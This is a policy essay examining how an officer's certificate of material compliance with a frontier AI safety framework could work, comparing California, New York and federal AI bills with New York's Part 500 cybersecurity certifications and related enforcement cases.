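# Certifying material compliance with a frontier AI framework before deployment

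## What would a certificate of compliance with a frontier AI framework say?

A frontier AI framework is a developer's written set of protocols for assessing, managing and mitigating catastrophic risks from its most capable AI models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released its first framework in September 2023. By May 2025, 12 companies had one, according to *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025). The frameworks began as voluntary promises, but since January 2026 California has required the largest developers to publish a framework and comply with it. The law firm Davis Polk (2025) advised companies to treat their own published text as a regulatory requirement.

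The Californian law and the main federal bill define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The harm must come about in one of a few ways, such as the model helping someone make a biological weapon.

A compliance certificate would be a signed statement by a named person that the developer has met the requirements of its framework. The natural time to ask for one is just before deployment. Deployment means making a model available for third parties to use, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model.

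### Inside a framework

The California Legislature's *California § 22757.12* (2025) lists ten topics that a framework has to address. They include how the developer sets its risk thresholds, how it uses third parties to assess risks, how it protects model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and how it reviews all this when deciding whether to deploy. The core of most frameworks is a set of conditional promises, which Anthropic calls "if-then" commitments. If a model exceeds a certain level of capability, the company must bring in stricter safeguards. Safeguards that a framework requires in this way are called mitigations.

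In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, a model reaches the "High" threshold for biological and chemical weapons if it can give novices (people with only a basic technical background) enough help to create known threats of this kind. The help must be meaningful compared with what tools already offered in 2021.

Before deployment, OpenAI runs automated evaluations on each covered model to find out whether it has reached a capability threshold. Each evaluation has a score, fixed in advance, that indicates the model may have reached the threshold. For biological weapons, the questions cover five stages, from the first idea to the release of the agent, and include topics such as troubleshooting laboratory work. A model that refuses to answer would look less capable than it is, so OpenAI aims to test a version that almost never refuses. Staff compile the results into a Capabilities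 Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders. The group can ask for deeper work, such as expert red-teaming (deliberate attempts to draw out harmful behaviour), before it decides whether the model has reached the threshold.

If it has, OpenAI must have security controls and safeguards against misuse in place before it releases the model. It might train the model to refuse harmful requests, monitor users, or restrict access to people it trusts. A second document, the Safeguards Report, lists, for each way the harm could occur, the safeguards against it, the evidence that they work and the remaining risk. The Safety Advisory Group then makes a recommendation, OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, and a committee of the board oversees it.

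Some of these steps are easier to certify than others. A signer can check from records whether the evaluations ran and whether the reports reached the group. Whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk is a judgement, and a signer can most readily confirm that the right people made it on the right evidence. The commitment to third-party evaluation is looser still. OpenAI promises to work with outside evaluators only if it deems that a deployment warrants deeper testing, and only "when available and feasible", so a release that no outsider has tested may comply in full.

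### The sentence, part by part

Here is the kind of sentence at issue, composed as an illustration and not taken from any statute:

> I certify that, as of this date, the company has materially complied with its frontier AI framework in respect of model X.

"I" is the officer who signs, speaking in their own name about what the company has done. Anthropic's *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework*, a two-page outline for legislators, would require each company to name a corporate officer primarily responsible for compliance, confirm before deployment that it has implemented its framework, and certify compliance. The outline leaves open whether that officer has to sign. An early draft of SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required the chief technology officer to sign an annual certification under penalty of perjury. Requiring an officer's signature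 matters because a company can issue a statement without any one person having checked whether it is true.

"As of this date" separates duties already due from those due later. The evaluations, the reports and the decision all come before release, so the signer can state that they have happened. Monitoring users comes after release, so the signer can state at most that the arrangements for it exist. "Has complied" is also ambiguous, since it could mean that everything was in order on the day of signing or throughout development. These readings can differ under OpenAI's framework, which requires safeguards during development at the "Critical" threshold, the level above High, whatever the company's plans for release. A company that installed those safeguards months late, but before signing, would have complied under the first reading but not the second.

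A certificate also has to identify the model by version and terms of release, not just by name, and explain how the tested variant relates to the released one. OpenAI's framework can apply again to an existing model when the company lets customers fine-tune it (train it further for their own purposes), publishes its weights, or ships an update that turns out unexpectedly capable. OpenAI also measures capability on a variant that refuses few requests, which may not be the variant it sells.

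The phrase "its frontier AI framework" could also refer to more than one version. Anthropic (2026) lists eight versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, four of which took effect between 24 February and 26 May 2026. The latest revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, and the same model might fall on different sides of that threshold under versions 3.2 and 3.3. OpenAI is also rewriting its Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). California gives a developer 30 days to publish a material modification, so the version in force on the day of release may not yet be public.

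A certificate would also need to name the document it covers, because some developers have two. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is its framework for the purposes of Californian law, but OpenAI (2026) says the older Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. Anthropic likewise has both a Frontier Compliance Framework and a Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI's two documents state its biological threshold in nearly the same words but differ in what they count as severe. The Preparedness Framework is about thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, while the *Frontier Governance Framework* includes risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses.

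With the blanks filled, the sentence might read: "I, the chief safety officer, certify that from 1 March to today the company materially complied with version 3 of its framework in respect of this version of model X, as offered through its paid interface without fine-tuning." The remaining term to define is "materially", which sets the standard of compliance.

### How it differs from its neighbours

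The transparency reports that developers must publish before or at deployment are already rather like certificates. In California, a report covers basic facts such as the model's intended uses, and the largest developers add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, the extent to which third-party evaluators took part, and other steps taken to fulfil the framework. A developer can put all this in a system card, the technical description that usually accompanies a new model. But a list of steps taken does not state that these were all the steps required, and the Californian section does not require any individual to sign the report.

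In a compliance audit, an outsider checks whether a developer followed its framework. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill, a large developer would hire an independent auditor every year to report whether it had "substantially complied" and to describe any material deviations. The lead auditor would sign the report. Homewood and colleagues use "audit" only for checks against legal duties, which tend to be more formal, and call a voluntary check a "review". An audit can therefore also end in a certificate, but an outsider signs it on an annual timetable, whereas the developer's own officer certifies compliance for a single release. The officer could rely on a recent audit for some things, such as whether internal controls work, but not for tests run after the audit finished.

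A safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company has introduced safety cases, and that a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use or from internal use to public release. If a framework requires a safety case, the signer certifies that staff wrote one and that the right body reviewed it, but the argument could still be wrong.

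Unlike a licence, a certificate does not by itself give a developer the government's permission to release a model. The developer releases it on its own authority, without needing an official's approval. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that OpenAI advocated licensing for powerful models in 2023, but the FRONTIER Act would license the organisations that assess developers rather than the models.

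### Compliance and adequacy

Complying with a framework means doing what it requires. Whether the framework is good enough to keep risk down is a separate question, usually called adequacy, so a developer can comply perfectly with a framework that requires little.

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, for example, names harmful manipulation, which includes influence operations and election interference, as one of four systemic risks. OpenAI describes three tiers of capability for cyber offence and biological weapons but none for manipulation. It calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and suggests that monitoring after release may work better than evaluations before it. OpenAI could therefore release a highly persuasive model without testing it for manipulation, and an officer could truthfully certify compliance on that point. OpenAI may be right about monitoring, since an influence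 operation depends a good deal on how people use a model at scale, but the certificate would not be evidence for or against that view. The American definition of catastrophic risk does not cover manipulation, but it does cover loss of control, for which OpenAI also describes most of its tiers as exploratory and liable to change substantially.

The FRONTIER Act would assess compliance and adequacy separately. All large developers would undergo the compliance audit, and only the very largest would also have a licensed body assess whether their frameworks and safeguards are adequate. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation who supports the bill, compares this to marking an essay, where a quick glance shows whether the student answered the question but judging the argument is laborious.

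The comparison seems right about which task is larger, but it probably makes compliance sound too easy. Homewood and colleagues point out that key commitments may be open to interpretation, and that a reviewer may have to report that compliance with some requirement cannot be determined. One of their examples is Anthropic's 2025 statement that it "may also solicit external expert input" before its final decisions, which the company could not breach whatever it did. They suggest replacing such clauses with commitments that have a definite trigger, which would make a certificate harder to sign but more informative.

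This gives a developer whose officer must certify compliance a reason to promise less, or to soften a commitment shortly before it would bind. California requires developers to publish a justification for material changes, which is some check on this, but an officer who signs after the change is still telling the truth. A certificate would still give outsiders information they mostly lack. Homewood and colleagues observe that customers, governments and even a company's own board often cannot tell whether staff are following the framework.

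### What "materially" qualifies

The word "material" raises two questions that are easily confused: was the failure to comply significant, and was the statement about compliance significantly false?

In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the Responsible Scaling Policy and published a short list of shortfalls. It had completed its latest evaluations three days after the three-month interval ended, and some evaluations lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as prompting it to reason step by step. Anthropic judged that all of these lapses posed minimal risk. An officer asked that month to certify that the company "has complied" could not honestly have done so. If the certificate had said "has materially complied", the three-day delay would hardly have mattered. The missing techniques are harder to judge because a poorly prompted model can look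 safer than it is, though Anthropic thought the risk of substantial error was low.

The second question is about the certificate itself and the people entitled to rely on it. California law forbids a large developer to make a "materially false or misleading statement" about its compliance, unless the statement was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances. Anthropic's outline for legislators uses "material" in both senses. It would ban materially misleading statements about compliance and separately let an attorney general seek penalties for material violations.

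Whether a developer complied with its framework and whether its certificate is accurate are separate questions. Suppose a developer skips a required evaluation and its officer discloses this in the certificate. The noncompliance may well be material, but the officer has misled nobody. Now suppose the framework makes third-party evaluation optional, no third party tested the model, and the officer writes that one did. The developer has complied with every term of its framework, but the certificate contains a falsehood that a regulator or customer would care about a great deal.

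## Which AI laws and bills require such a certificate, or something close to it?

In a complete certificate, an officer would sign a statement before deployment that the developer has materially complied with its own framework. California's SB 53, the federal FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's proposals to legislators each contain only part of this. Drafts of SB 1047 would have required an officer to sign a certificate once a year, but it would have certified compliance with the bill itself. Anthropic's proposals concern the developer's own framework but don't specify who signs. The FRONTIER Act has the closest wording to "materially complied", since an outside auditor would report whether the developer had "substantially complied".

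The American AI rules already in force come from the states. As of mid-October 2026, Congress had not passed a federal AI law and was out of session until after the November elections, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

### From SB 1047 to Anthropic's proposals

An early draft of California's SB 1047 would have imposed duties on developers before they began training a covered model, including being able to shut the model down promptly and completely. A developer would have been exempt from these duties if the model had a "positive safety determination", roughly a finding that it would not come close to having a hazardous capability, even allowing for a margin of safety and for changes after training. Developers without this determination would have had to send an annual certification of compliance, signed by the chief technology officer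 or someone more senior, to the Frontier Model Division, a new office planned for the state's Department of Technology.

According to the California Legislature's digest of the bill, another draft, apparently the next, replaced the determination with a "limited duty exemption" and required the certification to be made under penalty of perjury. The officer would still have certified "compliance with these provisions", without the qualifier "materially".

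"These provisions" were the bill's own requirements, which a developer could not rewrite, so it would not have been tempted to soften a commitment shortly before an officer had to certify it. The drawback is that a statute has to be general. An officer can check from records whether a model crossed a score that the company fixed in advance, but under the bill the officer would have had to judge, at the risk of perjury, whether the company could shut a model down promptly.

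The certificate would also have been due annually rather than before each deployment. Because the duties began before training, it could have covered a model that nobody outside the company had used. But a model released a month after one certificate would have been on the market for most of a year before the next. Developers would have certified compliance only for models they could not exempt, which would have focused the officer's attention on the more dangerous ones.

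Another version of the bill from the California Legislature would have created a Board of Frontier Models, independent of the Department of Technology, to approve regulations. The governor vetoed the bill in 2024, so no officer signed a certificate under it.

Anthropic revived the idea in its July 2025 outline for legislators, which would have developers certify compliance with their own frameworks. A company would also have to describe the mitigations it had put in place and disclose its compliance on a public website. Anthropic treats this as separate from the duty to confirm, before deployment, that the company has implemented its framework.

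Confirming that a framework has been implemented is arguably a weaker claim than certifying compliance with it. A company that had written the procedures, appointed the committee and trained the staff could confirm implementation, but it could not certify compliance if it had skipped a required evaluation on the model it was about to release. The outline sets a deadline only for the confirmation. It lists the certificate next to the duty to publish a system card at deployment, so Anthropic may have meant companies to issue the two together, but the outline does not require this.

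Anthropic (2026) changed the proposal in its *Advanced AI Framework*, published in June. (Despite its title, this is a set of recommendations to governments, not a frontier AI framework.) Developers would now "certify annual compliance with their safety framework to the Agency", a government body still to be chosen, rather than post the certificate on a website. The new version drops the separate confirmation before deployment. At release, a developer would have to publish a system card only if the new model was materially more capable than the developer's earlier models or had materially weaker safeguards than a comparable model.

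Anthropic still wants each framework to identify the corporate officer primarily accountable for implementing it. But the duty to certify falls on the developer, so someone other than this officer might sign the certificate.

There is a reasonable case for annual certification, because a certificate covering a whole year can address monitoring after release and the company's internal use of its models, neither of which an officer can fully vouch for on the day of deployment. An annual certificate is much less useful for preventing a bad release, since a developer could skip an evaluation in January, deploy the model, and not have to account for it until December. Anthropic's proposal partly makes up for this with risk reports at least every six months and an independent evaluator who reviews them, but the evaluator would assess the level of risk, not whether the developer followed its framework.

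### The state laws

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to ZwillGen, a law firm. Some of its duties apply to every frontier developer, and the heavier ones apply to those with annual gross revenues above $500 million. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* estimates that the heavier duties cover five to eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft.

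SB 53 does not require an officer's certificate. It does ban materially false or misleading statements, so a company that announced "we have complied with our framework" would already be taking a legal risk much like a certifier's. But SB 53 does not require a company to make that statement, even in its transparency report, whereas a certificate requirement would.

California also allows a developer to publish the report when it deploys the model, which gives regulators and outside researchers no time to read it first. A duty to certify "before deployment" would have the same weakness unless the law set an interval between certification and deployment, or at least required the officer to sign before anyone could approve the release.

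SB 53 was a much more modest bill than SB 1047, but the trade group TechNet still opposed a version of it unless it was amended, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. CSIS, comparing state bills up to June 2026, found that the most demanding ones had made little progress, while approaches that match existing industry practice had become law. The fate of the officer's certificate fits this pattern, because the leading companies already published frameworks but did not have executives swear that they complied with them.

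New York's RAISE Act, as amended, uses much the same definitions as California's law, including the core definition of catastrophic risk. The text published by the New York State Senate also has separate sections on disclosure by large frontier developers and on rulemaking. As of December 2026, the Act has been enacted but is not yet fully in force. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (April 2026), although WXXI News reported in October 2026 that developers must register from November.

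Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, SB 315. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, a developer's framework must describe how it uses third parties to assess both catastrophic risk and the effectiveness of its mitigations. A transparency report is due before or at the same time as deployment. The framework must also cover how the developer reviews its assessments and mitigations before deployment "or extensive internal use". A company may use a new model heavily in its own research for months before selling it, so a certificate due only at deployment would arrive after much of the exposure to some risks, such as loss of control. Under a framework like the one Illinois requires, a certificate could be tied to the earlier decision to begin extensive internal use.

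### The federal bills

In June 2026 a discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act proposed national rules of the same type. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that the draft's framework requirements closely track the state laws. The main duty would be to "write, implement, comply with, and publicly post" a framework, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue would also have to hire a licensed "independent verification organization" to check both whether they followed their framework and whether it was adequate.

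The summary mentions only one signed certification in the draft, and it does not apply to developers. When an outside fellow is temporarily placed at a government agency, the fellow and the head of the agency would both have to certify that the fellow would not perform inherently governmental functions.

The FRONTIER Act, which Representative Obernolte introduced in July, grew out of this draft and keeps the plain duty to comply. The House text defines a large frontier developer as one with more than $50 million in gross revenues and at least $1 billion in AI-related development spending over the previous three years. Each would have to write, implement, comply with and publish a framework. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for the frameworks' contents, which would limit how far a developer could weaken its promises to make compliance easier.

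The bill then provides for three documents that each do part of a certificate's job.

The transparency report under section 4(d) has the right timing, since a developer would have to publish it before or at the same time as deploying a new model. It would contain much the same information as California's report, including the risk assessments and other steps taken under the framework. The duty would also apply to an existing model after a "substantial modification", meaning a significant change in how the developer deploys it that calls for a new risk assessment. The bill gives releasing the model's weights as one example. If the deployment is confidential for security reasons, the developer could postpone publication but would have to send the report to the Under Secretary by the time of release.

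Nobody has to sign this report. The bill would forbid a developer from knowingly making an inaccurate statement in it, or conveying a false impression, about any subject the report must cover, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. This ban is stricter than California's in that the inaccuracy does not have to be material. But it is also narrower, because it applies only to the report, which does not have to cover overall compliance with the framework. A false claim of full compliance in a blog post would seem to fall outside the ban.

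Unlike the transparency report, the compliance audit under section 4(c) would require the lead auditor's signature and set a standard, "substantially complied". The auditor would have to give the reasons for any "material deviations" and recommend improvements. In the report, the auditor would also assess the developer's internal controls, including whether the developer has designated senior people to implement the framework and given them enough power to do it. The developer would have to publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report.

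The bill defines neither "substantially complied" nor "material deviations". Because they are separate items in the report, an auditor could presumably find both at once. Suppose a developer ran every required evaluation on six models but left out an important one on the seventh. An auditor might well conclude that the developer had substantially complied over the year and still list the omission as a material deviation. A certificate for the seventh model alone would not count the work on the other six, so the same omission could matter more there than in an annual audit.

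Very large developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI-related spending over three years, would also need the third document, an assessment report from a licensed verification organisation at least every six months. The report would mainly cover adequacy. The lead partner would sign the most detailed certification in the bill, stating that the report is accurate and omits no material information, that the organisation was qualified and free from conflicts of interest, and that the assessment followed the regulations. The developer would then have to send the Under Secretary its own report, which would include the organisation's determination on whether the developer conformed to its framework, but the developer would not have to make its own finding about compliance.

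Regulations might still require an officer's certificate, because the bill would let the Under Secretary prescribe "approaches, formats, and procedures" for the reports. A signature line on the transparency report looks like a matter of format. But a statement that the company has complied with its framework would add to the report's content, and a developer could argue that Congress had not authorised that.

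According to the *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* from Rep. Trahan's office, the bill would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, third-party auditing or incident reporting, and it is aimed at SB 53, RAISE and SB 315. A state law requiring an officer to certify compliance with a frontier AI framework would probably count as such an obligation.

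Anthropic has circulated a rival bill. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) described it in November as an early, private draft that puts the company's June recommendations into legislative form. The firm's short summary covers testing, safety plans, public reports on new models, whistleblower protection, incident reports and regular review by outside evaluators. It does not mention the annual certificate of compliance, though a summary that short could easily leave one out. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, wrote that the draft "doesn't include everything we would ultimately like to see passed into law", in a statement quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*.

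The draft does involve another kind of certification. Hashim (2026) points out in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that it sets no standards or licensing requirements for the evaluators, who can certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI predicts that they will compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The objection is a good one, and part of it also applies to the FRONTIER Act, which licenses only the organisations that assess adequacy. Its compliance auditors would not need a licence. They would have to demonstrate competence and have no financial interest in the developer, and the developer could not make their pay depend on the result, but it would still choose them.

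Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported in September that senators were debating whether the commerce secretary should be able to request proof that developers are taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. Under this approach, the government would ask for evidence when it wanted some and judge whether the steps were reasonable, regardless of what the developer's framework promised, so a developer that had fully followed a weak framework might still fail.

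Senator Maria Cantwell's plan of 7 October is closer to a certificate in its timing. According to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*, independent audits would verify that developers meet federal safeguards before they release covered models. This is the only one of the federal proposals that clearly requires an outside compliance check before release. However, the audits would measure compliance with federal safeguards rather than the developer's own framework, and the plan is an outline, not yet a bill. Senators left for the election recess without advancing a comprehensive AI package.

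The main texts compare as follows.

| Text | Status in late 2026 | What the developer or auditor must do | When | Who signs | Standard | False statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, early drafts | Vetoed in 2024 | Certify compliance with the bill | Every year | Chief technology officer or a more senior officer | Plain compliance | Penalty of perjury in one draft |
| SB 53 (California) | In force since 1 January 2026 | Follow a published framework; publish a transparency report | Report before or at deployment | No signature required | Plain compliance | No materially false or misleading statements about compliance |
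| FRONTIER Act, transparency report | House bill, not enacted by mid-October | Report risk assessments and other steps under the framework | Before or at deployment | No signature required | Plain compliance with the framework | No knowing inaccuracy or false impression in the report |
| FRONTIER Act, compliance audit | Same bill | Report on compliance and on internal controls | Every year | Lead auditor | "Substantially complied", with material deviations listed | No separate ban in the audit provisions |
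| FRONTIER Act, verifier's assessment | Same bill | Assess whether framework and safeguards are adequate | At least every six months | Verifier's lead partner | Adequacy | No knowing material misrepresentation or omission |
| Anthropic's outline, July 2025 | Proposal | Confirm that the framework is in place; certify compliance | Confirmation before deployment; certificate undated | Not specified | Plain compliance | No intentionally false or materially misleading statements |
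| Anthropic's recommendations, June 2026 | Proposal | Certify compliance to an agency | Every year | Not specified | Plain compliance | Same ban, with penalties for material misrepresentation in the certificate |

### Where "materially" is missing

California's SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act require developers to comply with their frameworks, and neither uses the word "material" in that duty. Both use it often elsewhere, to describe the risks that count as catastrophic and the framework changes that a developer must publicly justify. SB 53 also uses it to describe the false statements it forbids.

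An officer in California who certified material compliance would therefore be certifying less than the law requires. If a large developer today finished its evaluations three days late, as Anthropic once did, the certificate would probably be true, but the developer would still have failed to comply with its framework under the plain words of the statute.

This could make developers reluctant to offer such a certificate voluntarily. If an officer certifies that the company "materially" complies, a regulator could ask which immaterial failures the officer had in mind, and the officer might have to list small violations. A statute could solve this problem by using the same standard for the certificate and for enforcement. Anthropic's 2025 outline partly addresses it. The certificate would state compliance without the qualifier "materially", but the attorney general could seek penalties only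 for material violations, and companies would have 30 days to correct a failure.

The FRONTIER Act similarly requires the developer to comply, but has the auditor report on whether it substantially complied. A favourable audit would be useful evidence, but it would not establish that the developer had met its legal duty.

The auditor probably gets the softer standard because nobody reviewing a year of work at a large company can check every step and honestly vouch for all of it. An officer who signs for a company with hundreds of staff working on a model is in much the same position. SB 1047 would still have required the officer to certify plain compliance, under penalty of perjury in one draft. A careful officer might have refused to sign because of a trivial lapse, while a careless one might have signed without checking.

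## How does New York's cybersecurity certificate of material compliance work?

New York's Department of Financial Services (DFS) had the same difficulty with its cybersecurity rules, and in 2023 it changed what it asks executives to sign. According to JD Supra's *Are You Ready for It?*, a firm that found any gap in its compliance under the older rules could not certify for that year, even if the gap was minor and the firm closed it quickly. A firm now either certifies that it "materially complied" or files a different document admitting that it did not.

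Lawyers call the rules Part 500, after their place in New York's regulations (23 NYCRR Part 500). They apply to banks, insurers, mortgage companies, money transmitters and virtual currency businesses, among others (ComplianceForge, *NY DFS Cybersecurity Regulation (23 NYCRR Part 500) Compliance Guide*). DFS adopted them in 2017, and NYDFS's *Amended Cybersecurity Regulation* (2024) presents them as the model for several later rules, including the Federal Trade Commission's Safeguards Rule.

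DFS will also help regulate AI. The New York State Legislature's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* makes an office inside DFS, which reports to the superintendent, responsible for implementing the Act.

### The two filings

Section 500.17(b) of the regulation requires a firm to send DFS one of two documents by 15 April each year, covering the previous calendar year.

A firm that met its obligations files a certificate stating that it "materially complied" with Part 500 during the year. Paul Hastings' *You've Got Mail* quotes the regulation's requirement that the certificate rest on "data and documentation sufficient to accurately determine and demonstrate such material compliance". The firm therefore needs evidence to determine whether it complied before anyone signs, and an examiner must be able to follow that evidence afterwards. A chief executive who relied only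 on verbal assurances from staff might be right that the firm complied, but could not demonstrate it.

The evidence can come from officers, employees and outside vendors. The firm does not send it to DFS but must keep it for five years. Paul Hastings advises firms to assess their whole cybersecurity programme against Part 500 before certifying.

The file has to cover weaknesses as well as successes. According to the regulation as quoted by JD Supra, this includes anything that needs "updating or redesign", the remedial work the firm has done, and its plans and timelines for the rest. A regulator may still ask which immaterial failures the officer had in mind, but the certificate can stay short because the firm keeps a fuller account that DFS can ask to see.

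The firm's highest-ranking executive and its chief information security officer (CISO) both sign the certificate, according to Shearman & Sterling's *NYDFS Finalizes Significant Amendment to Part 500 Cybersecurity Regulation*. If the firm has no CISO, the senior officer responsible for cybersecurity signs instead. The CISO is likely to know which controls work, and the chief executive can usually find the money to fix the others. Because both sign, neither can easily claim that compliance was the other's responsibility.

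The chief executive should also learn of problems before the April certification. JD Supra's *New York Raises the Bar Again* notes that the CISO must now report material cybersecurity issues promptly to the firm's senior governing body or a senior officer. If the report goes to an officer, DFS expects the officer to pass material issues on to the governing body.

A firm that did not materially comply with Part 500 files an acknowledgment of noncompliance. In it, the firm must identify every section it did not materially comply with, describe the nature and extent of the failure, and give a timetable for fixing it.

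Suppose an insurer discovers in June that for four months staff could open their email from home without multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password). It fixes the problem the same day, so by the following April the control has worked for ten months. But the certificate covers the whole calendar year, so the insurer still has to decide whether the four-month lapse was material. If it was, the insurer should file the acknowledgment, even though it has already fixed the problem.

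The duty to list sections suggests that a firm should judge materiality one section at a time. If a firm could average over the whole of Part 500, one with excellent encryption but no incident response plan might still certify, and few firms would ever need the acknowledgment. Judging each section separately is stricter than the FRONTIER Act's audit, which assesses compliance overall.

A firm also has to know which rules applied when. The amended regulation took effect on 1 November 2023, but Data Protection Report's *NYDFS finalizes cybersecurity rule amendments* (2023) lists later dates for particular duties. Most changes applied from April 2024, the new encryption requirements from November 2024, and the new requirements for multi-factor authentication and equipment inventories from November 2025. A firm certifying for 2025 therefore had to meet this last group for two months of the year.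 The filings due in April 2027 will be the first to cover a full year under the complete rules. An annual certificate for an AI developer would need a similar record of when each framework version applied.

### How "materially" got into the rule

DFS circulated a first draft of the amendment in July 2022, revised it in November 2022 and June 2023, and adopted the final text on 1 November 2023 (WilmerHale, *NYDFS Finalizes Amendments to Cybersecurity Regulations*, 2023). It answered earlier comments in a 92-page assessment, which the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2023) called "an impressive work product" when it wrote about the revised draft in August 2023.

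According to Data Protection Report, DFS later agreed to add "material" before "compliance" in the clause about data and documentation for the certificate. DFS said this matched its intent to let firms certify if they had materially complied during the year.

Without the added word, a firm could have certified material compliance but would have needed documents that demonstrated compliance, with no qualifier. A firm with one trivial gap could have met the standard for the certificate but not the standard for the documents, because its records would show the gap. A legislature could easily make the same mistake in an AI law by adding "materially" to the sentence the officer signs and forgetting the clause that says what records the developer must hold.

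Alston & Bird observe that DFS changed the standard from "in compliance" to "materially complied" without defining the new term, and they expect the change to give firms some flexibility. It probably does, but it also carries a risk. The firm has to decide in April whether a gap was material, and DFS may look at the same gap years later, when it knows what the gap led to. The same lapse looks more serious if an attacker has since exploited it.

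The regulation also uses "material" elsewhere. For example, a firm must report a cybersecurity incident that will probably do material harm to a material part of its usual business, according to Data Protection Report. Whether a gap could allow such an incident is a sensible first test of whether the gap is material, but it is too narrow to be the only test because it considers only harm to the firm's operations. The theft of a mailbox full of medical records could harm patients without interrupting an insurer's work. An AI developer that measured its shortfalls by their effect on its own business would make the same error on a larger scale, since most of the people at risk from a catastrophe are outside the company.

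### Certificates in the enforcement record

The clearest example of a bad certificate predates the amendment. An employee of Residential Mortgage Services approved a multi-factor authentication request even though she knew she was not trying to log in, which gave an intruder access to her email. The company learned of the phishing attack and blocked the access, but took no further action. In 2020 it still certified that it had complied with the regulation throughout 2019, according to Crowell & Moring's *Recent Cyber Incidents Likely to Expose Lacking Substance in Risk Assessments*. In a consent order settling the case, DFS called the response "inadequate" and found that the company had also failed to notify it within the required 72 hours. Jaeger (2021) reported a $1.5 million fine.

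The company had multi-factor authentication but failed to investigate and report an intrusion. A signer who worked through a list of technical controls could have correctly marked that control as in place and still signed a false certificate. One missed notice was enough to rule out certifying under the older wording. Under the newer wording, the company could have argued that the failure was immaterial, though that would be hard to claim about an intrusion nobody had investigated.

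Healthplex, a licensed insurance agent and adjuster, settled with DFS for $2 million in August 2025. It had moved its email to a new system in 2021 and, according to DFS, then failed to put multi-factor authentication on web access. Steptoe's *Three Key Takeaways from the NY DFS Healthplex Settlement* adds that the company had no policy for deleting old data in that system, so the mailbox the intruder entered held more than 100,000 emails. According to Pillsbury, the breach exposed private data of tens of thousands of people. Healthplex took over four months to notify DFS.

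The National Law Review lists accurate annual certificates among the lessons of the case. A certificate for 2021 would have used the older wording, under which either missing safeguard would have prevented the company from certifying. The company probably could not have certified under the newer wording either, because the control was missing from the system that held the sensitive data and the missing deletion policy made the breach much larger.

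The migration also shows how a truthful certificate can go out of date. A firm may have a control in place one year, change its systems, and sign the same form the next year without noticing that the control did not move with the data. An AI developer could make the same mistake between two releases, for instance by offering a new model through a new interface without connecting the monitoring that its framework requires.

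Accounts of the orders from 2026 mostly describe the underlying failures and do not mention certificates. Delta Dental paid $2.25 million in April over a 2023 breach. Hunton's *Delta Dental Agrees to $2.25 Million Settlement with NYDFS* lists the violations as keeping files too long, notifying DFS months late and having no written incident response policy. A money transmitter paid $250,000 in August after a ransomware attack. The National Law Review's *NYDFS Secures $250,000 Cybersecurity Settlement with Money Transmitter* lists a poor risk assessment, a programme based on that assessment, and software update policies that left out many of the products the company used. In November, Rocket Mortgage and Nationstar Mortgage agreed to pay $6.75 million over allegations that they had reported incidents late and failed to protect customers' data (Appel, 2026, *Rocket Mortgage pays $6.75M to NYDFS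 over alleged cybersecurity lapses*). The settlement followed an investigation of a major breach at Mr. Cooper, a mortgage company that Rocket bought in 2025 (LaMantia, 2026, *Rocket Mortgage agrees to pay New York $6.75M in cybersecurity penalties*).

DFS may have found it easier to prove that a firm lacked a policy than to prove that its officers were wrong to certify. Either way, it can penalise the failure without relying on the certificate. This suggests that much of the certificate's practical value comes before any enforcement, when two executives have to gather the evidence and decide which form to file.

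The record also gives little guidance on what "materially" means. Any certificates that followed from the failures at Residential Mortgage Services and Healthplex were in the older form, and the accounts of the later orders describe no dispute between DFS and a firm over whether a gap was material. A lawyer advising an AI developer could learn much from these orders about what DFS considers a serious lapse, but could not cite them for a definition of "materially".

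Nearly all of these cases began with a breach. *Cyber Enforcement Hits Hard* describes another group, in which eight car insurers paid a total of $19 million after intruders took driver's licence numbers and dates of birth through online quoting tools. It concludes that DFS examines the integrity of a firm's compliance programme as well as the breach. That seems right, though a breach is usually what prompts DFS to look. Small breaches are common enough in finance to expose a fair number of weak programmes. The harms that frontier AI frameworks address should be very rare, so a regulator that waited for one before checking the certificates would act much too late.

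### What an AI law could borrow

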